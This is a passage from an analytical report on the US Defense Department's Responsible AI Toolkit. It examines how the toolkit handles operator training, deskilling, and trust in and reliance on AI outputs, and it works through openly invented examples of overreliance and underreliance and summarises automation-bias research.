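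The most persuasive reason is that the military services and commands control training. A project team cannot order a headquarters to free its officers for a two-day course, and CDAO cannot rewrite an intelligence school's curriculum through a voluntary toolkit, so it makes sense to ask people about the things they do control.

A question the team leaves to someone else may never reach that person. Suppose testers find that officers miss most of the dropped qualifications. The project team records this and delivers the system. The command's trainers have only the vendor's manual, so they write a course about menus and passwords. Everyone has done their own job, but the course doesn't teach the officers what to look for.

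An item that required a handover would prevent this. One item in the questionnaire comes close. It requires the team to name who will track stakeholders' concerns and tell them how changes in the system or its context may affect them. This could ensure that officers hear about an update that made the summarizer worse at dates, but the testers' finding was true from the first day and so isn't a change. The original training item also comes close, since teams must describe how they ensure that end users understand the system's limitations and errors. A team could meet it by sending the findings to the trainers or by giving a short briefing itself. Neither item requires the receiving command to confirm that it has the findings and will act on them.

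Such a requirement could be short. The team would state which organization will train the operators, who there received the Statements of Concern, and what that person agreed to do about them. CDAO would not have to set a competence standard or interfere with the services' control of training. Some teams would get no reply from the command, but a reviewer could at least see before fielding that the signature was missing.

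CDAO acknowledged early on that the toolkit was incomplete in this area. The toolkit's executive summary says that it "starts with technological governance" and that later versions will include organizational governance and operational guidance. Two years later, *Operationalizing AI Assurance* (Johnson, 2025) listed additional features such as links to other standards, more versions for particular uses, automation and improved dashboards. The list had no separate entry for operational guidance, although a version for a particular use could include some. The paper also described a portal for sharing reusable tools and documents. Projects could share their findings about operators there too, but trainers would need to know to look for them.

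### Civilian toolkits

Like other fields, defense directs most of its questions and tools at builders. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023) analyzed 27 AI ethics toolkits to find out whom their makers expected to do the ethical work and how the toolkits supported it. It found a mismatch between the work the toolkits call for and the help they provide, particularly with power and politics inside organizations. A staff officer who needs another twenty minutes to check a summary before a briefing has this kind of problem. Better software may reduce it, but somebody at headquarters also has to be willing to delay the briefing.

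In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025) sorted more than 220 responsible AI tools by who would use them and at what stage. The great majority were for designers and developers working on data and models. Far fewer were for leaders, deployers, end users and affected communities, or for the stages of deciding what a system is for and deploying it.

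The DoD's persona list leans the same way, with nine of nineteen entries for people who build systems or handle data. The comparison is loose because Kuehnert and colleagues counted tools, not roles. The DoD toolkit does cover the stages that most civilian tools neglect, because SHIELD begins before a team has decided to use AI and continues after fielding. Even so, the people answering its questions are mostly builders and managers throughout.

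Operators could also help design the system. NIST's *Appendix A*, which describes the roles in an AI project, lists domain experts among the designers, alongside data scientists and socio-cultural analysts. A staff officer who has summarized port reports for years is a domain expert in this sense, and could help write the specification as well as comment on the finished product.

Kuehnert and colleagues also found that few of the tools had any validation. A project team that follows a link from a SHIELD item to an open-source tool should therefore check whether anyone has shown that the tool works, especially since DoD offers the original list only as illustrations.

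## What the toolkit asks about operator training and competence

Operators answer few of the toolkit's questions, but several items concern what they understand and how well they do their work. These items appear in four of SHIELD's seven stages, from the assessment before development to use after fielding. To address them all thoroughly, a project team would need to decide how to measure operators' understanding, budget for training, test whether the training worked and watch for a later decline, but it could also answer most of them in a sentence each.

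### Before the system is ready

In the assessment stage, CDAO asks, "How will user understanding be measured?" It doesn't specify what users must understand or how to measure it. A team could give equal weight to knowing which menu exports a summary and knowing that the model can drop the word "unconfirmed". It could also ask officers to rate their own understanding from one to five, though an officer who has never noticed an error may well choose five.

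CDAO also asks about "latent constructs", which are qualities that are hard to measure because nobody can observe them directly. This question could lead a careful team to a better test of officers' understanding. Understanding is a latent construct, and a quiz score is only a sign of it, so the team should check whether officers with high scores catch more errors.

The most demanding question in this group is whether all of a team's Statements of Concern and mitigation actions have "benchmarks of success and failure". It doesn't mention users, but it can cover their training. If the summarizer team lists training as a way to keep unconfirmed reports from reaching the commander as fact, it needs to decide what result would show that the training had failed. This is close to a standard for training, but it applies only if the team records training as a mitigation. A team that relies on links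 to the source reports, and treats the course as routine, needs a benchmark only for the links.

In the acquisition stage, CDAO asks whether the team and the vendor have budgeted for eleven activities, including user training and tests of how people and machines work together. They can answer yes however small the budget is. For example, the vendor's price might include one training day at delivery, which would cover only the officers at headquarters that week. Still, the question is well timed, because a team that has budgeted nothing by this stage will struggle to pay for a serious test before fielding.

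The item in the same stage that deals most directly with competence requires teams to establish the "procedure and scope for user testing". CDAO adds two questions about what operators do, which is harder to fake than what they claim to know: "What are the possible sources of human error?" and "How will operator performance be evaluated and how can it be improved?"

Asking about sources of error also helps avoid blaming every mistake on poor training, since a well-trained officer can make the same mistake because of a short deadline or a badly designed page.

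However, neither question specifies how many operators should take part in the tests or how experienced they should be. The vendor could ask five of its own employees to play staff officers. They would probably handle the software well but have little idea which details matter to a commander.

### The training items

The original version of the toolkit has three items under the heading "Train Users" in the deployment stage. The wording is the same in CDAO's overview of the life cycle and in the interactive *RAI Toolkit*.

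In the opening item, teams describe the processes or training that teach operators about the system's functionality, limitations and errors, the procedures for flagging and reporting, and "how to fix errors". Of the original toolkit's training items, this is the closest to a syllabus, and it is a decent one. A course for the staff officer could cover how to load reports, which details the model tends to lose, what a typical error looks like, whom to tell, and how to correct a sentence from its source. But the list is about the system, so a team could cover all of it without checking that officers can still do the job by hand.

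The next item is "Evaluate whether the training was successful." Of the items on competence, this one most clearly requires evidence. But CDAO doesn't define success, so a team could offer evidence as weak as a feedback form on which officers say they enjoyed the course.

Under the last item, teams take further steps "to increase adoption and successful use", but these two goals can conflict. If the officer receives a batch of reports in a format that the summarizer has never handled, deciding to read them all instead is good judgment, but a team that measures adoption would count it as a failure. CDAO may have been thinking of the opposite case, in which officers ignore a tool that works, which is also a waste. A team can only tell these cases apart if it knows when the tool should be used.

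The toolkit also places operational testing just before training in the deployment stage, so a team that follows the list in order may test with officers who haven't taken the course. The team could use the results to decide what to teach, but not to judge whether the training worked. For that, it would have to test again after the course, which none of the three items clearly requires.

CDAO requires teams that build dashboards for senior leaders to say what training and testing ensure that the leaders understand the information. The items on training operators, who are closer to the system's errors, do not mention testing as directly. Teams must also set up audits or other oversight of operational users, alongside audits of the system and its components. An audit of users could record how often officers open the source reports, or only who has logged in.

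### After fielding

At the use stage, the *RAI Toolkit* adds deskilling, the loss of an ability because a machine usually does the work. Teams have to establish procedures for monitoring and addressing "human degradation/deskilling, error, and misuse." The same item covers model drift. Together with the questionnaire on responsibility flows, this item gives a project a procedure and a person to carry it out, but still no baseline to measure against.

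Even with a baseline, monitoring for a decline in skill would miss officers who joined after the summarizer was introduced, since they have no earlier skill to lose. The team would need to compare them with officers who learned to read forty reports unaided, before all of those officers have left.

This matters most when the tool is retired. Teams must plan for retirement and make the timetable clear to operational users. A few months' notice helps the headquarters only if its officers use the time to practice working without the tool.

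Teams must also "ensure incremental training processes and plans are in place". This could refer to training people, but engineers also use "incremental training" to mean updating a model with new data, and the surrounding items don't make clear which is meant. A later item is clearly about people: "Ensure training of users is updated to remain operationally relevant". It is weaker than the matching item on models, which teams must retrain "sufficiently and frequently enough", because a team could revise its course after every update without retraining anyone who had already taken it. An officer who attended in January would then not know about a fault that appeared in March.

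The table sets out the items of the original version, together with the relevant question from the responsibility questionnaire.

| Stage | Matter | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Measuring user understanding | Question |
| Assessment | Benchmarks for mitigations, which may include training | Question that calls for a standard |
| Acquisition | Budget for user training | Question |
| Acquisition | Evaluating and improving operator performance | Question |
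| Deployment | Training on functions, limits, errors and reporting | Question |
| Deployment | Whether training succeeded | Evidence |
| Deployment | Adoption and successful use | Names the matter |
| Deployment | Audit or oversight of operational users | Names the matter |
| Use | Monitoring of deskilling, error and misuse | Names the matter, with evidence to follow if the team carries out its procedure |
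| Use | Updated user training | Names the matter |
| Responsibility questionnaire | Who watches for declining ability | Question |

These items do not give an instructor enough information to write a course. They do not include a list of the tasks an officer must be able to do, the number of hours available or a pass mark. They also do not specify whether officers must qualify before using the tool, how soon they should take a refresher, or what happens if they fail.

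Most of it is better left to the project or the military services, for the same reasons that count against a single pass mark. But CDAO could require every team to state in advance what it will do if the training doesn't work, since it wouldn't need to know the details of each project to do so. As the item stands, a team could evaluate its training, report that it failed and still field the system immediately.

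DAGR, the guide for scoring risks, offers a partial remedy. A team can list poorly trained officers as an operational risk and escalate it if the score is too high, but the team has to think of listing it.

### Judging whether the training worked

The generative AI version has four items under "Train Users". In item 6.2.4, the team explains how it will judge whether the training succeeded. None of the training items is a gate item, meaning one that CDAO recommends for every use case, but suppose the summarizer team decides to answer 6.2.4. The figures that follow are invented.

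A weak answer might read: "We will count the training as successful if 90 percent of officers complete the online course." If 114 of 120 officers finish the 45-minute course, the team reports 95 percent. The item gives a reviewer no grounds to reject this answer, which resembles a standard because completion could have fallen short of 90 percent. But the completion rate doesn't measure what officers learned. An officer can finish the course without listening to it, and the rate would be the same if the course never mentioned that summaries can drop the word "unconfirmed".

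To give a strong answer, the team would test what officers do. It would give each of forty officers who have finished the course two sets of forty reports, with two hours for each set. Each set would contain ten points that the commander needs to know, such as that a source could not confirm the loading of vehicles. The officers would prepare one page from each set, and testers would count how many of the ten points are right.

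For one set, the officers have the summarizer and can open the reports behind each sentence. The testers have altered its summary so that four of the ten points are wrong. For the other set, the officers have only the reports. Half of the officers start with the summarizer and half without it, so that practice and tiredness affect both results about equally. The testers also vary which set each officer does with the summarizer, in case one set is harder.

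Before the test, the team decides that officers should correct at least three of the four planted errors on average and that, if they don't, a second officer will check every summary against its sources until they do. Four months later, the same officers repeat the test with new reports.

| Average result (invented) | After the course | Four months later |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors corrected, of 4 | 3 | 1 |
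| Points right with the tool, of 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Points right without the tool, of 10 | 8 | 7 |

The officers pass at first and fail after four months, while the completion rate is still 95 percent. Officers who correct only one planted error probably need to start checking habitually again, perhaps through a refresher in which they find errors in real summaries. The drop from eight to seven without the tool looks like deskilling, which is usually treated with practice by hand. The team also learns that four months is too long to wait for a refresher, and can test after two months next time.

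The team should be careful about blaming the summarizer for the drop from eight to seven, though, because the new reports may be harder. To find out, it could give the same reports to officers at a headquarters without the summarizer. If those officers score eight both times, the summarizer is the more likely cause. With forty officers, a one-point difference could also be chance, depending on how widely their scores vary.

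The test doesn't show that the headquarters should abandon the tool, because testers planted far more errors than the officers would normally meet. If the summarizer usually gets one point in ten wrong and officers correct a quarter of its errors, an average page will contain 0.75 wrong points, or one if they correct nothing. The same officers now get three wrong when they work by hand. The commander may therefore receive better briefings from officers who have become worse at both checking and reading. That trade-off is reasonable while the summarizer works and its errors are minor, but less so if the network fails or the one wrong point is about the loading of vehicles.

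Officers in a test also know that someone is watching, and may guess that the summary contains errors. They will probably check less in routine work, so their test results are likely to be better than their usual performance.

Each round takes 160 hours of officers' time (forty officers for four hours each), and two rounds take 320, not counting the time to prepare the reports. Few projects would, or should, do this for a tool that formats travel requests. A smaller team could test ten officers and still learn far more than it would from a completion rate. A team would have to identify the hours it needs when it answers the budget question in the acquisition stage.

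### A chatbot for the whole workforce

The toolkit's items on competence suit a system like the summarizer fairly well, because it has a project team, a task and a known group of officers. GenAI.mil, DoD's platform for giving its workforce access to commercial chatbots, has no single task. MeriTalk's *Marine Corps Adopts GenAI.mil Platform* reports that DoD rolled it out in December 2025. Users can chat with it, upload files, get answers from their own documents and search the web.

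According to DoD's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, 80,000 personnel were using commercial AI tools in December 2025 and 1.5 million in June 2026, about 43 percent of the workforce (Rogelberg, 2026, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*). By early July, GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). These figures count people, so someone who has tried the chatbot once may count as much as someone who drafts every report with it.

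"Operator performance" is hard to evaluate for a system like this because the user chooses the task. One person drafts a letter and another compares two maintenance contracts. The staff officer could ask for a summary of forty reports, as long as none were classified, because the Marine Corps allows only controlled unclassified information on the platform. A test with errors planted in port reports would show little about how well the officer checks a contract.

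Users can also build agents, small programs that each carry out a task. DoD officials counted more than 100,000 of them, according to MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD*. An agent that summarizes port reports is much closer to what the toolkit was written for, but its builder may be one officer working in spare time without a program manager. Spending one hour on the training items for each agent would take more than 100,000 hours, or about fifty years of full-time work for one person. It would make more sense to reserve the items for agents that other people depend on, because a colleague who borrows an agent may not know what it is supposed to do, as the officer who built it does.

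Kristen Smith (2026), in *Marine Corps Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise Generative AI Platform*, describes a January 2026 Marine Corps message that warns of inaccurate, biased or incomplete output. Users must independently verify results before putting them into official products, and they remain accountable for what they produce. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't give users the competence or time they need to verify results.

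The Marine Corps evidently considers training important. Major Christopher Clark, its AI lead, told a MeriTalk event in July 2026 that "training is really the key" to wider use of the platform. He said some Marines were jumping in while others were very hesitant, and he wanted them to feel comfortable with the technology and know how to use it. He also wanted leaders to go beyond introductory instruction and show people how to use it in their own jobs.

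His last suggestion is the most promising for competence, because people recognize errors most easily in work they know. Comfort is a more doubtful aim. It would help the hesitant Marines, who may be rejecting good output, but those who started readily are probably comfortable already and may need a course that makes them slightly less comfortable. A trainer who counts new users would miss this second group.

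Time was also short in parts of the department. A Navy memorandum of January 28, 2026 directed all Department of the Navy organizations and commands to move to GenAI.mil by April 30 (Edwards, 2026, *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI*). Three months is enough to move accounts and teach the basics, but it leaves little time to work out what a supply clerk and a lawyer each need to check. Rogelberg cites a Brookings study that found federal agencies often had few resources to train staff in AI. The study ran only to the end of 2025 and covered the government as a whole, so it is weak evidence about GenAI.mil.

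A lighter approach to training may be justified if the work is routine. Christina Dance of Workday, a software company, told MeriTalk that the department was applying its agents to paperwork and keeping them away from "the pointy end of the spear". But some of the paperwork matters. Michael described using AI to spend five hours drafting a report to Congress that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. Another official, Jacob Glassman, said that his team had called one such report its best in five years. Rogelberg cautions that it is not yet clear how good the work is.

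Reports to Congress would be a good place to test how well staff catch errors in drafts. Congress required about 1,400 of them from DoD in 2020, so many offices do similar work and could share one test. Trainers could plant errors in a draft, such as a wrong budget figure or a missing caveat, and see how many the staff correct in the time they normally have. They could also record whether the five hours include checking. Everyone else on the platform could take a short common course on verification, with further tests only for groups whose mistakes would have serious consequences.

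The *RAI Toolkit* is still useful for the questions it raises about change. It requires teams to monitor a system for novel uses and plan to revise their assessments when it gains new functions. GenAI.mil began with Google's Gemini. On August 31, 2026, officials announced that ChatGPT and Grok were joining it (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the number of people with access at three million. The toolkit's web application doesn't keep answers, so users can't look there to see whether anyone at DoD revised an assessment for the new models. As with any update, users would have to learn the typical errors of each new model, and trainers would need new examples.

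## What the toolkit asks about trust and reliance

Even good training doesn't solve the problem of reliance. The original version of CDAO's toolkit addresses this problem mostly through trust. Teams have to measure operators' confidence and consider how to increase it, but few items concern what operators do with a particular output. The 2024 generative AI version comes closer to addressing behavior. For example, it includes a question about whether users have a way to double-check the system's output.

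### Confidence in the original version

CDAO's *SHIELD Assessment* contains the original version's only mention of automation bias, in a step on data analysis. The items around it concern how people collected and labeled the data and which definition of fairness suits the project. Someone looking for questions about operators has little reason to search there, and a data specialist may read "bias" as a flaw in the dataset. The step also comes before development, when there is usually no output for officers to rely on, so the team can plan for automation bias but can't observe it in how officers use the system.

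Teams may also leave such biases in place if they are "leveraged in ways that contribute to system success". This exception has a sensible use, although it is odd to allow it for automation bias. For example, if officers tend to read the top of a summary closely and accept the rest, the vendor could put every unconfirmed claim at the top.

The toolkit's main item on trust comes in the acquisition stage. CDAO's *SHIELD Development/Acquisition* requires the team to answer whether it has measured the "justified confidence/trust" of operational users, whether the level is acceptable, and whether it can be increased, but does not ask whether it should be lower.

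The question about acceptable levels resembles a standard, but CDAO doesn't define "acceptable". An item in the assessment stage partly makes up for this by covering whether all "confidence measures" have benchmarks of success and failure. However, a team could set only a minimum, such as an average of at least 5 on a seven-point scale, and officers who score 7 and never open a source report would pass.

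CDAO could reasonably reply that more justified confidence is always good, because teams increase it by improving the system or testing it more. But a team can't apply this reading with a questionnaire, which records only how confident people are. To find out whether that confidence is justified, the team must compare it with the system's actual error rate, which none of the three questions requires. The slash in "confidence/trust" also suggests that the two are interchangeable.

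The emphasis on increasing trust fits CDAO's aims for the toolkit. CDAO's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?* gives "enhancing and promoting justified confidence" as one of its purposes, and CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* says responsible AI "enables warfighter trust" and so brings more capability to the battlefield. This concern is reasonable, because DoD gains nothing from a good system that its people refuse to use, and critics inside the department might otherwise see the toolkit as an obstacle. But a team with this aim will naturally look for officers who trust the system too little, and may not check whether others trust it too much.

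The team must answer the same three questions for other stakeholders, such as commanders. The commander may trust the briefing because an officer has checked it, while the officer checks less because testers have approved the model. If the team surveys each group separately, it will find high confidence in every group and may miss that each is relying on another to catch the errors.

Other items concern what operators see and understand. CDAO asks whether the system automatically includes an explanation of its behavior in its output, and whether the team has used tools for explainability, uncertainty or competence estimation to "increase assurance and reduce human error". It then asks how the team is tracking whether people understand these measures correctly, which is among the best reliance questions in the toolkit. For example, the team would have to ask officers how they read a summary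 marked "confidence 0.9", since some may think it means that nine sentences in ten are right, and others that the whole page is 90 percent certain to be right.

In the testing stage, CDAO asks whether end users can "appropriately understand how outputs are produced and what they mean". This question begins with "If applicable" and covers both explainability and interpretability, which can require quite different tests. Once the system is in use, CDAO says teams must "continue to collect trust and assurance metrics". These metrics could show that officers' trust is rising month after month, but the instruction includes no guidance on whether the team should welcome the rise or worry about it.

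### What changed for generative AI

CDAO wrote the 2024 version to implement a department memorandum on the risks of generative AI. One of its new questions, in item 2.5.2, concerns humanlike features that could mislead users. CDAO's *SHIELD Ideation*, the matching stage of the original, has no such item. A chatbot that writes "I've gone through all forty reports" sounds like a colleague who has read them, so an officer using it may assume that it would also have mentioned anything doubtful.

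Other questions concern hallucination, which is fluent output that is false or has no basis in the source material. The summarizer could, for example, mention a ship that appears in none of the forty reports. An officer can find the dropped word "unconfirmed" by opening the report behind the sentence, but an invented ship has no report behind it. The link for that sentence would be blank or lead to a report about something else, and the officer would need to know that either may mean the ship was invented.

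The question about a means of double-checking output is the most useful addition, because an officer who has no way to check the output can only accept it or redo the whole job. The question would be better if it specified an independent check, because an officer who asks the same model "Are you sure?" may get the same error again or lead it to abandon a correct answer. Independent checks include comparing the summary with the forty reports or consulting a second officer who hasn't read the summary.

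The version also covers on-screen warnings. A team can satisfy this with a permanent banner saying that AI output may contain errors. Because the banner applies equally to every page, it gives officers no reason to check one page more carefully than another, and they will probably stop noticing it within a week. A warning that two of the reports disagree about the loading would be far more helpful, though the vendor would have to build a way to detect such disagreements.

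At least two of the original trust items have no counterpart among the 2024 items: the instruction to keep collecting trust and assurance metrics after fielding, and the instruction in CDAO's *SHIELD Integration & Deployment* to increase adoption. The omission of the metrics instruction matters more, because a single measurement of trust before fielding soon goes out of date, whereas generative AI tools have spread quickly through DoD without an instruction to increase adoption.

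CDAO's standard *RAI Toolkit* on the web still covered measuring trust in September 2025. It included the questions about justified confidence, so a team with a language model can use them too.

### A nine-item questionnaire

The toolkit points teams to a "Trust in Autonomous Systems Test" for measuring trust. The link leads to *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, a presentation by Porter and Fealing (2022) at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization that works for DoD. The test is actually called the Trust of Automated Systems Test, or TOAST.

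TOAST has nine statements, and a person rates their agreement with each from one to seven. Four concern understanding, such as whether the person knows the system's capabilities and limits. The other five concern performance, such as whether the system behaves consistently and whether the person feels comfortable relying on its information. Researchers have tried it with military-affiliated and civilian samples, and found that the answers fall into these two groups and that the scores predict scores on related concepts.

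Porter and Fealing explain that researchers previously had to infer trust by watching how much a person relied on a system. A questionnaire is an improvement if a team wants to know about trust. It takes a few minutes, works before a system is in regular use, and can show that officers who use the tool every day dislike it. But it was invented to measure trust separately from reliance, so it would be strange to use it to measure reliance.

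The two groups of answers are more informative when reported separately. Suppose one officer gives the summarizer 7 for performance and 3 for understanding, while another gives it 5 for both. Averaged over the nine statements, the first officer's score is about 5.2 and the second's is 5.0. A team that reports only the averages will see two similar officers and miss that the first is a good candidate for a closer look, because they think highly of a tool they admit they don't understand.

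The understanding score is a self-rating, so an officer who wrongly believes the model copies sentences word for word could still score highly.

### Guidebooks and explanation tools

The toolkit also points to guidebooks on human-machine teaming, the study of how people and automated systems divide and coordinate work. One such guidebook is the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (2018) from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. It gives engineers questions to ask operators, organized by themes such as predictability and calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. Engineers then turn the answers into requirements. For example, if officers say they never open links that take them out of the document, the team could require the source text to appear beside the summary.

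A guidebook of this sort improves a design but doesn't measure how people behave with the finished product. CDAO said in 2023 that it planned a guidebook on red-teaming for human-machine teams. Red-teamers, who deliberately try to make something fail, usually attack the model, but they could also test reliance directly by trying to get an officer to accept a false summary.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, is a tool for explaining a single output of a model. It makes many slightly altered copies of the input, for instance by hiding parts of an image, and records how the output changes. It then fits a simple formula to those results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula shows which parts of the input mattered most to the output.

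SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, divides a model's output among its input features using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a payoff fairly among players. A feature's share is its average contribution over every order in which the features could be added.

Suppose an image classifier estimates the chance that a ship is loading vehicles from only two features, the presence of trucks and the presence of a moving crane. Its estimate is 0.2 with neither, 0.5 with trucks alone, 0.3 with the crane alone, and 0.8 with both. Trucks add 0.3 if they come first (from 0.2 to 0.5) and 0.5 if they come second (from 0.3 to 0.8). The SHAP value for trucks is the average, (0.3 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.4. The same method gives the crane (0.1 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.2. Together, the two values account for the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.8.

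From this, an analyst can learn that the classifier bases its answer mainly on trucks, but not whether the ship is loading vehicles. If this port always has trucks parked on the quay, an analyst who knows the place will see that trucks are a poor clue there and will discount the answer. A newcomer may see "trucks: 0.4" and find it convincing. The explanation is equally accurate in both cases, but whether it improves reliance depends on what the person already knows.

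Both tools work better for systems that produce a number or a label than for the summarizer. A page of text contains hundreds of connected word choices, and a separate chart for each would be of no use to an officer with two hours.

| Instrument | What it measures or produces | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| TOAST | Operators' stated views of the system's performance and of their own understanding | Whether they accept right output and reject wrong output |
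| Human-machine teaming guidebook | Requirements for the design | How operators behave with the finished system |
| LIME | Which parts of an input mattered most to one output | Whether the output is right |
| SHAP | Each feature's share of one output | Whether the output is right |
| Uncertainty or competence estimation | How likely the system is to be wrong about an input | Whether the operator notices and acts on the estimate |

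### Two officers with the same acceptance rate

None of these instruments measures reliance, and counting how often operators accept advice doesn't measure it well either. Suppose the classifier gives two officers, A and B, the same 100 recommendations, each on whether a ship is loading vehicles. Eighty are right and twenty are wrong. When an officer rejects a recommendation, they report the opposite. Each officer accepts 80 recommendations, and both give the classifier the same score on TOAST.

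| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 76 | 64 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 4 | 16 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 4 | 16 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 16 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 92 | 68 |

Two rates bring out the difference:

Overreliance = wrong recommendations accepted / all wrong recommendations

Underreliance = right recommendations rejected / all right recommendations

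Officer A's overreliance is 4/20 (20 percent) and Officer B's is 16/20 (80 percent). Underreliance is 4/80 (5 percent) for A and 16/80 (20 percent) for B. B is worse on both measures, although the two officers have the same acceptance rate and trust score. B accepts 80 percent of both the right and the wrong recommendations, so B's decisions don't depend on whether the classifier is right. An officer who accepted every recommendation would get 80 correct, 12 more than B.

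If *p* is the share of recommendations that are right, *O* is overreliance and *U* is underreliance, the share of correct decisions is

*p*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *O*).

For A this is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.92, and for B it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Trust affects the result only through *O* and *U*, and it can easily lower one while raising the other.

Increasing confidence can improve decisions, which complicates the complaint that CDAO asks only about increasing it. If B accepts right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, raising that rate from 80 to 100 percent increases correct decisions from 68 to 80, so by that measure B should trust the classifier more. But B would then accept all 20 wrong recommendations instead of 16, which may be worse overall if accepting a wrong recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

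Suppose accepting a wrong recommendation does *c* times as much harm as rejecting a right one. For an officer like B, more acceptance is better as long as *c* is below *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Above 4, B should accept less. If a false report sends the only surveillance aircraft to the wrong port, *c* could well be 10, and B would do less harm by rejecting everything. In the toolkit's assessment stage, CDAO asks whether it is better to minimize certain types of error, given their consequences. The question is about the system's errors, but a team could also use the answer to estimate *c* for the officers' decisions.

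To become like Officer A, however, Officer B needs a way to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, such as a clearer picture or more time. Raising or lowering B's trust would not provide this.

To calculate either rate, testers must know which recommendations are right and have enough wrong ones. If a classifier is 98 percent accurate, 100 recommendations will contain about two errors, so an officer's overreliance can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. Testers can solve this by planting more errors, but that may make officers suspicious. The assumption that rejecting advice reverses the outcome also holds only for yes-or-no questions. An officer who rejects a summary still has to read the reports and may make mistakes.

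Another weakness of the formulas is that they count every acceptance as reliance, even if the officer would have reached the same conclusion alone. Researchers often deal with this by having people answer first, then showing them the advice and letting them change their answer. A person who switches from a right answer to a wrong one has clearly relied on the advice too much.

### Who accepts wrong advice

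Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn took roughly this approach in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a preregistered experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft in a military scenario and could revise their answers after receiving advice. The experiment varied whether the advice came from a human or an AI system, and whether the adviser sounded highly competent or less so.

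Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience with AI were slightly averse to algorithms. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge, then leveled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on how difficult the task was and how the adviser was described.

This should worry anyone planning a short introduction to AI for a large workforce, because the course might move people from mild suspicion to the point where automation bias is greatest. The experiment doesn't prove that it would, because it compared people who already differed in what they knew and did not train anyone. The participants were also members of the public, with no commander waiting for an answer. Still, the risk is a good reason to measure overreliance after a course as well as before it.

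Longer training may not be enough either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. All had completed 20 hours of AI training. The group that received sound advice throughout scored 84.9 percent on average, while the group that received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 percent.

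Part of this gap may come from the good advice the second group missed in those three cases, rather than from harm caused by the bad advice. A third group working without any advice would have separated the two effects. Even so, the result is discouraging for anyone who expects professional judgment to filter out the errors, because physicians have more expertise in diagnosis than most people have in the tasks they give a chatbot, and these physicians had been warned about AI in general.

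### Whether explanations and warnings help

CDAO treats explanation as a way to reduce human error, but with language models, explanations can increase it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. When the model explained its answer with supporting details, participants relied on it more, which reduced underreliance on correct answers and increased overreliance on incorrect ones.

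Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The first finding supports linking each sentence of a summary to the report it came from. The second is harder to apply to design, but trainers could teach officers to look for contradictions.

An explanation may still help if it makes the AI's advice easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. Overreliance depended on the effort and benefits of checking, including how difficult the task and the explanation were and how much money was at stake. On this account, people who accept wrong advice are often making a rough judgment that checking isn't worth the effort. A staff officer with ten minutes left makes the same judgment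 under more pressure. A link to the relevant sentence in the right report reduces the effort of checking, while three more paragraphs of the model's reasoning add to it.

Warnings also have mixed effects, and their wording matters. In an earlier experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less and answered more accurately, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker, statistically insignificant effects.

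That result complicates the toolkit's question about humanlike features. A system that writes "I'm not sure" imitates a hesitant person, but the phrase seems to have made people more careful. A team that removed all first-person language to avoid misleading users might also remove a useful warning. CDAO is concerned with features that mislead, so the team could keep the phrase if the system used it only when its answers were less reliable. If the phrase appeared at random, officers would check the wrong sentences.

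*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared three ways of discouraging people from blindly accepting a language model's advice. The 400 participants answered logic questions or estimated quantities in images, saw the model's advice and then answered again. The interventions reduced overreliance but generally did not make reliance more appropriate overall. In some conditions, people also became more confident after making the wrong choice about whether to rely on the advice.

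Suppose a new warning makes Officer B accept only 60 percent of recommendations, still without telling right from wrong. B now accepts 12 wrong recommendations instead of 16, so overreliance falls from 80 to 60 percent. But B also rejects 32 right ones instead of 16, and correct decisions fall from 68 to 56. A team that measured only overreliance would report that the warning worked. If accepting a wrong recommendation is ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the team would be right, because the weighted error total falls from 176 to 152. If the two errors are equally harmful, the total rises from 32 to 44, and the team should remove the warning.

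## What the toolkit asks about the human decision

An officer who can recognize a wrong output also needs the time and authority to reject it. ExecutiveGov's *CDAO Introduces Toolkit for AI Ethical Compliance* (2023) reports that Craig Martell, who headed CDAO when it released the toolkit, said his office had promised processes to "design and employ human fail-safes". A person can serve as a fail-safe only if they can stop a bad output before it causes harm.

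### Human involvement in item 2.5.3

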